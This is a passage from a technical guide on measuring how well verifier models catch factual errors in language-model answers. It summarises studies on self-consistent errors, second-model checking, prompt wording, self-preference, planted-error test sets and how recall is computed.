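When no source is available, a common way to check an answer is to ask the generator the same question several times. The answers tend to vary more when the generator has not learned the fact. Semantic entropy, a widely used version of this check, groups the answers by meaning and measures how much they vary. It cannot detect a wrong answer that the generator gives every time.

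In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these self-consistent errors. They took a model's most likely answer to a question and sampled 15 more with some randomness. They classed a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and as an inconsistent error if any differed.

They then built one test set from each kind of error, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and ran several detectors on both. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B's answers to SciQ, a set of science questions. Each score is an AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5.

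| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gave its own answer | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe of the model's internal states | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.83 | 0.94 |

The semantic entropy result follows almost by definition. Self-consistent errors have no variation in meaning across samples, while some correct answers have a little, so the errors can appear more reliable than those correct answers. The drop in the other rows is more informative because those detectors do not compare samples.

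Self-consistent errors also matter more as generators improve. In two families of open models, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a growing share of all errors, and checks based on disagreement could catch a smaller share. Tan and colleagues do not know why models repeat these errors, but suggest common misconceptions in the training data as one possibility.

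Their remedy uses a second model. A probe is a small classifier that learns to tell right answers from wrong ones using a language model's internal numerical states. Tan and colleagues trained one probe on the generator's states and another on the states of a second model as it read the same question and answer. The final error score is a weighted average:

score = (1 − λ) × generator's probe + λ × second model's probe

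They chose the weight λ on separate validation data. When they trained the probes on one set of questions and tested them on the other, adding the second model raised AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the generator and the test set. These repeated errors were still harder to detect than varied ones.

The results depended on the choice of second model. For answers by Qwen2.5 7B, the generator's own probe scored 0.825. In this comparison, the probes were trained and tested on the same dataset.

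| Second model | Same family as the generator? | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Yes | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Yes | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.879 |

Using a larger model helped more than using one from a different family, and a model that was both larger and from a different family worked best. The method needs labelled answers for training and access to both models' internal states, so it can't be used with most commercial models, whose developers don't expose those states. Builders who can see only a model's written replies have to ask a second model for a verdict, which is a different method and has been tested less thoroughly.

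A second model can help only if it does not make the same mistakes as the first, and two published figures seem to conflict on how often models share mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, cites a 2025 analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

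The two figures have different denominators. Tan and colleagues' 9.6% is a share of all the questions that one model consistently got wrong, even if the other model got them right. The 60% is a share of only the questions that both models got wrong, and it comes largely from multiple-choice tests. When two models are both wrong on a question with four options, they would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time by chance. Kim and colleagues also found that larger, more accurate models have more highly correlated errors, so a second opinion may help less with the best current models than it did with the older ones Tan and colleagues tested.

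Song's own experiment tested written reviews by newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, and five errors were planted in each, 150 in total. The reviews came from Claude in new sessions, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%).

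That difference was statistically significant, but it does not show that variety was the reason. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The scoring may also have missed errors that Claude found, because a program matched the reviews to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, and 20 of Claude's 30 new-session reviews in the first run were in English. A partial check of the result on ReaLMistake, a benchmark of errors in model answers, was inconclusive.

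Song planted five types of error, only one of which was factual. In new sessions, Claude found 48% of the factual errors on average, GPT-5.4 58%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 48% and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash 35%. Song did not test these differences for significance, but they don't support using just any different model as the verifier. A weak second model can miss more errors than the generator would when checking its own work.

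A second verifier also adds false alarms. If a builder flags whatever either verifier rejects, the false alarms accumulate, as they do across the parts of a split claim. In Song's experiment, about 9% of the unmatched findings by GPT-5.4 and the Gemini models seemed to come from gaps in the reviewing model's knowledge, most often findings that a feature or tool did not exist. A verifier older than the generator is particularly likely to reject recent facts wrongly.

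### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to see

Recall depends on the generator as well as the verifier. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models, from Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, answer questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language, and check one another's answers. Each verifier received a question and a worked answer, but not the correct answer, then wrote out its reasoning and gave a verdict.

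Nearly all the verifiers tested by Zhou and colleagues rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when the generator was stronger, and this held in all three subjects. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3 32B. Strong and weak generators fail on different questions, which could have skewed the comparison, so the study used only questions that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, with one wrong answer from each generator per question.

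Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that weak generators leave obvious signs of error. They had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic slips in arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. These signs became less common as generators got stronger. The strong models' wrong answers tended to start from an early mistake and reason consistently from it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes a similar "error depth hypothesis", that stronger models make deeper errors that resist correction.

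This evidence is correlational. A more direct test would be to remove the obvious errors from the weak generators' answers and check whether verifiers then pass more of those answers.

Under this explanation, fine-grained factual errors may be hard to detect even in a weak generator's answer, because a detail such as a wrong year in a biography usually contradicts nothing around it. Recall on isolated facts may therefore fall less steeply than it did in mathematics as generators get stronger. Zhou and colleagues' knowledge questions were multiple-choice with worked answers, so their results do not show whether this happens.

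A builder would notice this cause as a drop in recall after changing the generator but not the verifier. The drop can cancel much of the better generator's benefit. Suppose the old generator gets 10% of answers wrong and the verifier catches 68% of those, so 3.2% of all answers are wrong and undetected. If the new generator gets 4% wrong but the verifier catches only 17% of those, the undetected share is 3.3%.

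Zhou and colleagues measured a milder version of this effect. On moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B gave correct answers 10.3 percentage points more often than Gemma 2 9B. After GPT-4o filtered out the answers it judged wrong, the difference fell to 2.5 points.

A larger verifier helped least where help was most needed, as GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B shrank when the generators became stronger. Verifiers trained to reason at length caught more errors on easier questions, but they produced much longer output and also did worse on stronger generators' errors. Verifiers told to solve the problem first still did worse on those errors.

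Verifying an answer also takes more than knowing the correct one. Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 32B could both solve nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, yet their balanced accuracy as verifiers on them differed by about 0.1.

These verifiers worked without sources. Checking answers against outside evidence seems more promising, since a page that gives the year as 1911 contradicts "1910" however well the rest of the answer reads. With any remedy, a recall figure applies only to the generator and verifier it was measured on, so a builder who changes the generator needs to measure recall again on errors from the new one.

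### The prompt is too general

A verifier may have the relevant knowledge and still not apply it to the word that is wrong. The question "Does this contain an error?" leaves the verifier to decide what to check. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the choice of question matters.

Their material was some distance from factual answers. They had GPT-4V write step-by-step moral judgements about scenes that combined a picture with a short text. They then made altered versions with one of three flaws: a missing premise, a contradiction, or an invented detail. Because the flaws were known, they could give the same material to a verifier with three different prompts:

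- A general prompt asked only whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.
- A second prompt defined the three types of flaw and asked which of them, if any, was present.
- A targeted prompt also told the verifier to check whether a necessary premise was missing.

| Prompt | False alarms on sound reasoning | Missing premises found | Contradictions found | Invented details found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
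| General | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| List of error types | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Targeted at missing premises | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

The list raised detection of missing premises by 48 points without adding false alarms. It also raised detection of the other two flaws, by 23 and 17 points, although Park and colleagues describe their detection as largely insensitive to the prompt. Invented details are the closest of the three flaws to fine-grained factual errors.

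The targeted prompt was a much worse trade-off. Suppose 1,000 pieces of reasoning include 100 with a missing premise and 900 that are sound. The list finds 79 of the 100 with 180 false alarms, while the targeted prompt finds 90 with 450. That is about 25 extra false alarms for each of the 11 extra finds. The targeted prompt also misses more contradictions and invented details than the list does.

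Asking a verifier the same general question several times does not replace asking a better question. Park and colleagues ran the check five times on each of 50 flawed pieces of reasoning for each type of flaw. A single run found 28.4% of the missing premises on average, and five runs together found only 42%. If the runs had failed independently, at least one of the five would have found 81% (1 − 0.716⁵), so the verifier kept missing the same flaws.

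Combining repeated verdicts also involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed errors. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models judge each of their own answers nine times, then compared flagging an answer when any, most or all of the verdicts were negative. Requiring more negative verdicts flagged fewer correct answers but also caught fewer wrong ones.

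For factual answers, the builder can start with a prompt that lists the expected types of error: wrong entities, numbers, dates, relations and attributions, overgeneralisations and unsupported details. It is unknown whether such a list helps as much with factual answers as it did in Park and colleagues' test, but the builder can easily test this by running the same labelled claims with and without the list and comparing recall and the false-alarm rate. If the list changes many verdicts on errors for which the evidence was already present, the old prompt was part of the problem.

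Running a separate check for each type of error adds false alarms with every extra check. Park and colleagues point out that a list also has a limit, because it helps most with errors that the builder has already thought of.

### The verifier favours its own text

If a verifier is too lenient on text from its own model family, it will miss errors when it checks answers from the same model or a close relative. Several recent studies find such favouritism, but they mostly measure preferences between whole answers.

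Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that gives its own answers high marks may be biased, or its answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with reference judgements that stand in for the answers' real quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a statistical model that allows for some judges being more generous overall, and still finds that judges favour their own answers and those of related models.

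This favouritism can be small. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges chose feedback from smaller models in their own families more often than the other judges did, by 3.8% and 2.6% respectively. None of these three results shows that favouritism lowers recall on factual errors, since a judge could prefer a familiar style and still notice a wrong date.

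Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, comes closer with an experiment on errors. It places the same mistake either in the model's own unfinished reply or in the user's message, and then lets the model continue. Everything else stays the same, so a model that corrects only the user's version must have had the knowledge to correct both. The measure is the "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (success rate with the error in its own reply ÷ success rate with the error in the user's message)

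Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that rate, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the error would reach it only 28% of the time when the error was in its own reply. Some of the errors were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

This is strong evidence that an error's place in a conversation matters, but weaker evidence that models favour their own writing, because the mistakes were planted and not written by the models. Tsui therefore attributes the effect to the text's role in the conversation and does not claim that models recognise their own writing.

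Changing the role helped less with natural errors. Tsui took mistakes in mathematics and facts that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, perhaps because they did not know the right answer.

Tsui's simplest remedy was to add the word "Wait" after the error, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Training on 5,306 examples of corrected mistakes reduced it by 76.0%. Since every item in the main test contained an error, these figures do not show how often the remedies would make a model "correct" something that was right. They also apply mainly to a generator that is meant to correct itself as it writes, because a separate verifier already receives the answer as a message from someone else.

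Starting a new session made little difference to error detection in Song's experiment. Claude's F1 score for finding the planted errors was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the conversation where it had written the text, a difference that was not statistically significant. The new session also hid the original request, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the conversation. A second review in the same conversation scored 21.7%, significantly below the new session. A new session takes little effort, so it is still worth using, but Song's result gives no reason to expect a large improvement.

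A builder can measure the disadvantage of checking one's own family directly, with two verifiers and labelled errors from two generators. Suppose models A and B each check both sets of errors, with these recalls:

| Verifier | Errors by A | Errors by B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% |
| B | 75% | 65% |

Comparing A's two figures is not enough, because A's errors might simply be harder to find. The following calculation cancels out differences in how good the verifiers are and how hard the errors are, as long as those differences add up in a simple way:

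own-family penalty = (70 + 75 − 60 − 65) ÷ 2 = 10 percentage points

If B had instead found 65% of A's errors and 75% of its own, the penalty would be zero, since both verifiers would detect A's errors at a rate 10 points lower than B's. A positive penalty does not prove favouritism, because a model may also miss its own errors for lack of the same knowledge it lacked when it wrote them. Using a different, equally strong model as the verifier helps in either case. The cause matters more when improving a verifier, because hiding who wrote the text does not supply missing knowledge.

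### The three errors in the Curie answer

The Curie answer shows why no single remedy is enough. Nobody has run these checks on it, so the table gives predictions based on the evidence above.

| Error | Why a verifier might pass it | What should catch it | What would probably fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| She "discovered radioactivity" | It is a popular mistake, so the verifier may share it. | A source that credits Becquerel | A co-occurrence lookup, or another closed-book model with the same belief |
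| Second prize in "1910" | The verifier may not know the exact year. | A page that dates the chemistry prize | A co-occurrence lookup, or repeated sampling if the generator always gives 1910 |
| The "only" person to have won two | Most of the sentence is true, and a general prompt does not point to the qualifier. | A prompt that asks for exceptions, or a list of double winners | A co-occurrence lookup, or a source that covers only Curie |

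The wrong year is the simplest case, because a verifier with the right page only has to compare 1910 with 1911. Without a source, asking the generator again would help only if some of its answers gave 1911. CorVer's lookup would probably reward the sentence without checking the year, because the first pair it extracted would be Curie and the Nobel Prize. Pairing Curie with 1910 might not catch the error either, since she isolated radium as a metal that year.

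The claim about radioactivity is harder because Curie did work on it, and many texts mention the two together. The error is in the verb, which CorVer discards. A second model might know about Becquerel, but it could also have picked up the same popular association. Even a source can be wrong, like the trivia article that gave the discovery as the reason for Curie's physics prize. A prompt that lists misattribution would at least direct the verifier to check who made the discovery.

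Checking the word "only" needs a different kind of search. A biography of Curie can confirm both of her prizes and never mention Linus Pauling, so the evidence against the claim is in pages about other people. In this respect the error resembles the missing premises in Park and colleagues' test, which the verifier could find only by bringing in something absent from the text. A strong model can probably recall that Pauling won two prizes, and may only need to be told to look for a counterexample whenever a claim contains "only", "first" or "never". A verifier that searches should look for everyone who has won twice, because a search for Marie Curie's prizes would mostly return pages that support the rest of the sentence.

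## Building a test set with known errors

To find out whether a remedy works, a builder has to measure recall, which requires a list of the errors in a text. People can search a model's answers for natural errors, which the model made unprompted, or plant errors in a correct text. Belikova and Rykov also distinguish an intermediate kind, which a model makes by itself under conditions meant to provoke errors.

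### Finding natural errors

Natural errors make the most realistic test because they are the ones a verifier has to detect in use, but they are scarce. At the 4.5% error rate that OpenAI measured for gpt-5-thinking, people would have to check about 2,200 claims to find 100 errors. According to *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), natural errors also occur unpredictably and vary between models, so a set collected from one model may not suit another.

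Annotators miss some errors too, probably the subtle ones most often. Suppose a set of answers contains 100 errors and the annotators find 80. A verifier flags 64 of those 80 and 8 of the 20 that the annotators missed. Its measured recall is 80%, but its true recall is 72%, and the 8 errors that only it found count as false alarms.

People also disagree about which words are wrong. Belikova and Rykov took 154 model answers in which several people had marked the errors, and scored each person's marks against the majority view of the others. The average F1 score was 0.65 for overlapping characters but 0.29 for exactly matching spans. A verifier as good as a typical annotator would therefore score poorly on an exact-match test. Planting errors avoids this problem because the builder knows which words changed.

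### Planting errors by type

Crude planted errors make a test too easy, so a useless detector can pass it. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) examined detectors that compare the general meaning of an answer with that of its source. When the wrong answers were answers to other questions, such a detector had a false-alarm rate of 0%. On a set of wrong answers by ChatGPT, most of which stayed close to the source and changed a detail, the rate was 100%.

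Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, plant subtler errors in summaries of news articles and Wikipedia pages. Their procedure has five steps:

1. A language model writes a summary of the document.
2. Another model finds the sentences in the document that support each summary sentence. Three models vote on whether the support is sufficient, and a sentence that fails goes back for rewriting until it passes.
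3. A model receives a summary sentence, its evidence and a type of error to introduce. It analyses the sentence, chooses a change and explains it.
4. The model writes the altered sentence.
5. The system stores the altered sentence with its evidence, error type, explanation and correction.

The planted errors fall into six types. Bai and colleagues also used the procedure to produce 15,660 training examples and trained two small open models on them. The table compares the one based on Qwen3 8B with GPT-4o, which had one worked example in its prompt. A planted error counts as found only if the model also named the right type.

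| Type | Example of a planted change | GPT-4o | Trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | Revenue that "should still reach" $9 billion has "reached" it. | 85% | 94% |
| Entity | An actress's last stage role moves to a different show. | 62% | 92% |
| Circumstance | "10 students and 2 teachers" becomes "2 students and 10 teachers". | 45% | 88% |
| Co-reference | A newspaper, not the district attorney, declines to comment. | 75% | 100% |
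| Link between events | A company announces delays before a strike ends, not after. | 0% | 89% |
| Added information | The summary gains a plausible detail that the document lacks. | 95% | 97% |
| No error | The summary is unchanged. | 92% | 88% |

Much of the checker's lead over GPT-4o comes from naming the error type correctly. When any flag on a wrong summary counts as a detection, recall was 98.9% for the checker and 88.4% for GPT-4o. The checker also wrongly flagged 12.0% of correct summaries, compared with 8.3% for GPT-4o. For a builder who only needs errors flagged, the checker's advantage would be much smaller than in the table.

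Training also helped less on natural errors. It raised Qwen3 8B's balanced accuracy at plain detection from 51.2% to 93.5% on the planted test set, but from 72.3% to 80.8% on FRANK, an older collection of errors that summarisation models made naturally. Some of what the checker learned applied to errors in general, but much of its success on the planted set came from training on errors planted the same way.

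Scores also depend on which model plants the errors. When Bai and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 plant a new set of errors using the same strategies, the checker's average score for naming the right error type fell from 92.3% to 81.5%. The score for GPT-4o, which had planted some of the original errors, fell from 64.7% to 44.2%.

Labels for planted errors can also be wrong. When people checked 100 of the training examples, they found no problem in 78. In 11, a part of the summary labeled correct contained a factual error, and in 3, the planted "error" was actually correct. For the test set of 519 summaries, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove doubtful items. People then checked 140 of the remaining summaries and found two wrong labels, both on summaries marked as free of errors. The filter clearly helped, but it may also have removed some difficult but valid cases.

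Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) take two further precautions in *HalluPeer* when they plant errors in reviews of scientific papers. They put each error where it would look natural, so a wrong number goes into a sentence about results and not into a remark about writing style. Another model then discards any change that doesn't alter the meaning. A detector trained only on these planted errors found every error that experts had marked in a set of real reviews. This is encouraging, but a detector with high recall can still raise many false alarms.

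With little extra work, the builder can add a control by having the model that plants the errors also reword some correct sentences without changing any facts. If the verifier flags these more often than untouched correct sentences, it is reacting to signs of editing, and its recall on planted errors overstates how well it detects factual errors.

### Choosing hard cases

Some test sets deliberately leave out easy errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) started from 623 peer-reviewed machine-learning papers. Xi and colleagues chose reviewed papers to limit genuine flaws, because a model that reported one instead of the planted error would get no credit. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each listed the main claims of every paper, then altered passages so that one claim no longer held. To remove easy errors, Xi and colleagues first showed each error to a fresh copy of the model that had planted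 it and discarded those the copy judged too easy. This removed 81% of GPT-5's errors but only 16% of Gemini's. Another fresh copy then searched the altered paper without being told where the error was, and they discarded any error it found, about half of those remaining. After all the filters, 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's were left. The final set has 713 altered papers with one planted error each, 448 by Gemini and 265 by GPT-5. Some of the original papers appear twice, once altered by each model.

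Five models then listed up to ten suspicious passages per paper, most serious first. GPT-5 did best, listing the planted error for 39.1% of papers and ranking it first for 9.0%. These figures are low partly because the filters had removed errors that looked easy or that a strong model could find on its first attempt.

The search is an imperfect filter. In the final test, GPT-5 found 30.9% of the errors it had planted, although it had missed all of them in its earlier search. That test scored matches more leniently, which explains some of the difference, but one failed search is also weak evidence that a model cannot find an error.

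People judged 110 of a sample of 118 planted errors to be valid. But these errors undermine a paper's argument, so the 39.1% recall is a poor guide to recall on wrong dates and names. Because every paper contained an error, the test can't measure the false-alarm rate.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects hard cases from summaries by ten language models. Some of the source passages were designed to provoke mistakes, for example by describing two unrelated people in the same profession. Five existing detectors judged each summary, and Bao and colleagues kept a passage only if the detectors disagreed about at least seven of its ten summaries. After they removed garbled passages, people marked the unsupported spans in the remaining 750 summaries.

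The best detector reached a balanced accuracy of 62.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. The five detectors used to pick the cases were almost guaranteed to score low. If they disagree about a wrong summary, between one and four of them flagged it, so their average recall on such summaries must be between 20% and 80%, or between 40% and 60% if the votes split three to two. Bao and colleagues report scores for four of the five, and all four scored between 51% and 56% when GPT-4o was given a simple prompt.

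Selection lowers the recall of other verifiers too, as long as they find the same errors easy. Here is an invented example with 1,000 wrong summaries:

| How the five detectors voted | Wrong summaries | New verifier flags | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged it | 700 | 686 | 98% |
| They disagreed | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| None flagged it | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Total | 1,000 | 796 | 80% |

On a test set made only of the disputed summaries, this verifier's recall would be 50%, although it catches 80% of all errors. Such a set also omits the errors that every detector missed, which may be the ones a builder most needs to know about. Bao and colleagues warn that their results hold only for challenging cases. Hard sets are useful for distinguishing between strong verifiers, but estimating how many errors will reach readers requires a random sample.

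People also struggle with hard cases. Half of the annotators had published research on the subject, but the annotators' agreement was sometimes no better than chance when they worked independently. It rose sharply after they discussed their differences. Bao and colleagues also added two labels for borderline cases. "Questionable" means that readers might reasonably disagree, and "benign" means that the added material is unsupported but true or sensible.

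### Deciding what counts as an error

Whether an answer counts as wrong depends on the labelling criterion. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had three small open models answer 300 questions each, and one person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. An answer counted as wrong if it contradicted the reference answer or contained any specific false detail. For example, "Paris, founded in 1887" is a wrong answer to "What is the capital of France?" because the date is false. True details missing from the reference did not count as errors.

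Many benchmarks get such labels from a language model instead of a person. Valjakka and colleagues therefore gave seven LLM judges the reference answers and compared their labels with the human labels. With a faithfulness prompt, the judges had to flag anything the reference did not support. With a factual-correctness prompt, they had to flag a detail missing from the reference only if it was false.

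The published counts are enough to calculate recall and false-alarm rates. For example, Llama 3 8B got 134 of its 300 answers wrong (44.7%). Under the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 missed 13 of these errors, so its recall was 121 ÷ 134, or 90%. It also flagged 20 of the 166 correct answers, a false-alarm rate of 12%.

| Generator | Wrong answers | Prompt given to GPT-5.4 | Misses | False alarms | Recall | False-alarm rate |
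|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 134 | Faithfulness | 1 | 110 | 99% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 134 | Factual correctness | 13 | 20 | 90% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 114 | Faithfulness | 3 | 127 | 97% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 114 | Factual correctness | 17 | 16 | 85% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 153 | Faithfulness | 0 | 144 | 100% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 153 | Factual correctness | 17 | 40 | 89% | 27% |

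GPT-5.4's perfect recall on Mistral 7B's answers is almost no evidence that it can detect errors, because it flagged 297 of the 300 answers. Most of the false alarms under the faithfulness prompt seem to come from true details that the short references did not mention. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra material from answers, the false-alarm rate under that prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

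The improvement came from the criterion, not the second prompt's greater length. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, lengthening the faithfulness prompt did not help, and shortening the factual-correctness prompt did not hurt.

Judges also apply the same instruction differently. Under the faithfulness prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 raised only 27 to 29 false alarms per set but had 9 to 18 misses. A weak judge can perform poorly even with a clear criterion. Under the factual-correctness prompt, Llama 3 8B missed 260 of the 401 wrong answers, a recall of 35%.

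GPT-5.4 achieved 85% to 90% recall when given the correct answer as a reference. It had to rely on its own knowledge for details that the reference did not cover, such as the founding date of Paris. A verifier in use has no reference and may do considerably worse.

The human labels also limit what these figures can show. A second annotator labelled 300 of the 900 answers and agreed with the first on 90.3% of them. GPT-5.4, with the better prompt, agreed with the first annotator on 86.3% of all 900. Because these two rates are so close, a difference of a few points in recall may reflect the labels as much as the judge.

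Answer length also matters. The three best judges disagreed with the first annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or parts of words), but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A longer answer gives both the judge and the annotator more details to get wrong. A builder whose generator writes long answers should therefore test the verifier on long ones.

### Letting a verifier contest the labels

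If human labels are unreliable, a verifier's correct answers will sometimes be marked wrong. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied research reports written by AI systems that search the literature. They asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

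Huang and colleagues responded with a procedure called Audit-then-Score, which works as follows:

1. Experts label the claims and give their reasons.
2. A verifier checks the same claims. Wherever it disagrees with a label, it has to submit its own verdict with evidence.
3. An auditor, either an expert or another AI system, compares the two arguments and changes the label if the verifier's case is stronger.
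4. The verifier receives its score on the revised labels, which become a new version of the benchmark.

Experts audited three verifiers in turn, each stronger than the last. The experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

The first audit shows how this happened. Only the verifier was right on 40 of the 143 hidden claims, and the expert accepted its correction on 32 of them. Only the expert had been right on another 23, and the verifier misled the expert on 4 of those. Both were wrong on another 16, and the audit corrected none of them.

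The rise to 90.9% may overstate how much the experts improved. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained planted errors, so an expert who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. Some of the improvement could come from experts becoming more suspicious, or from seeing the same claims several times. Still, the earlier score of 60.8% was far below 84%, so the experts had accepted many planted errors in their own fields.

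The procedure took more than 400 hours of expert time for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim. The first round of labelling accounted for about two thirds of the effort on the test claims, and each audit took less effort than the one before because fewer claims were in dispute. Auditing a random three quarters of the disputes would have given almost the same final accuracy, 89.5%.

Huang and colleagues then scored several verifiers on the benchmark, counting both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported. They published precision and recall for supported claims, from which we can estimate the rates for unsupported claims.

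| Verifier | Model | Accuracy | Unsupported claims flagged | Supported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | about 80% | 59% |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | about 25% | 1% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | about 75% | 12% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% | about 80% | 8% |

SAFE, which judges claims from search snippets, caught about as many unsupported claims as the best system but also rejected most of the supported ones. GPT-Researcher, a research tool that Huang and colleagues adapted as a verifier, accepted nearly every claim. Their own system, DeepFact-Eval, reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about the details that determine whether a claim is supported.

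DeepFact-Eval was also used to make the labels, as the verifier in the second and third audits. The labels could therefore drift towards the verifier's judgments, because only the labels it disputes are reviewed. As an invented example based on the first audit's rates, suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong. A verifier disputes 150 labels, of which 70 are wrong and 80 are correct. Experts accept 80% of its challenges to the wrong labels and 17% of its challenges to the correct ones.

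| | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 100 | 58 |
| Labels the verifier disagrees with | 150 | 80 |
| Verifier's measured accuracy | 85% | 92% |
| Verifier's true accuracy | 89% | 89% |

The audit makes the labels much more accurate, but the verifier's score goes from too low to too high. Of the 58 labels that are still wrong, 44 now match the verifier's output. Experts adopted 14 of these because of the verifier's output, and the other 30 matched it from the start.

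The same bias affects Huang and colleagues' check of older benchmarks. DeepFact-Eval agreed with 82.0% of the labels in Factcheck-Bench, and its estimated accuracy rose to 93.0% after a review of the disagreements. Many of the old labels were probably wrong, but reviewing only the disagreements can raise a verifier's score and cannot lower it.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can fit a benchmark to the reasoning and search habits of the systems involved. They plan to leave most future audits to AI auditors and bring the experts back once more than 5% of the verdicts have changed. A builder can also have experts review a random sample of uncontested labels, which is the only way to find mistakes that the verifier also makes. The builder can also score each verifier on labels that only other verifiers have contested.

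### What to record with the test set

The meaning of a recall figure depends on five choices that readers can't infer from the figure alone. The test set's builder should record them before testing any verifier.

| Choice | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Whether an error is a false statement or one that a source does not support, and how to label claims nobody can settle | The Curie answer's X-ray teams are correct under the first criterion but an error under the second if the source omits them. |
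| Source of errors | The generator, for natural errors; the planting model, error types and filters, for planted ones | "Natural errors by our current generator, random sample, no filter" |
| Evidence | What the annotators could consult, and what the verifier receives | Annotators searched the web, while the verifier sees one retrieved page and no reference answer. |
| Date | The day on which the labels hold, as in JSFactCheckBench, and the version of the labels | "Four people have won two Nobel Prizes" was correct until 2022. |
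| Error prevalence | The share of items that are wrong, both in the test set and in ordinary use | 45% of the answers in the test set, but 5% in use |

A sensible plan is to use a random sample of the generator's own answers as the main test and to plant errors only of types too rare to appear in it. The builder should report recall separately for natural and planted errors, because a combined figure would depend on the proportion of each. If the sample also contains enough natural errors of a planted type, comparing recall on the natural and planted errors of that type shows whether the planted ones are too easy or too hard to detect.

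Prevalence needs two entries because precision depends on it, and test sets usually contain far more errors than ordinary answers do. Of Valjakka and colleagues' 900 answers, 45% were wrong. Across the full set, GPT-5.4 with the factual-correctness prompt had a recall of 88%, a false-alarm rate of 15% and a precision of 82%. At a prevalence of 5%, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 23%.

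## Computing recall and its uncertainty

Recall is the number of errors found divided by the number that exist. Both numbers depend on whether researchers count errors by word, span, sentence, claim or whole answer, and in ordinary use nobody knows how many errors exist.

### One output, many recalls

The verifier in the first section caught two of the three errors in the Curie answer (the year 1910 and the word "only"), missed the claim about radioactivity, and raised two false alarms. Suppose it did this by flagging "in 1910", "only", "radium" and "the two of them". Two annotators marked the real errors. One marked them broadly, as "discovered radioactivity", "1910" and "the only person to have won two". The other marked just the words that need to change: "discovered", "1910" and "only".

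| Unit | Recall | Broad marks | Narrow marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | wrong words flagged ÷ all wrong words | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Span, exact match | marked spans that equal a flagged span ÷ all marked spans | 0 of 3 (0%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Span, containment | marked spans that contain a whole flagged span ÷ all marked spans | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
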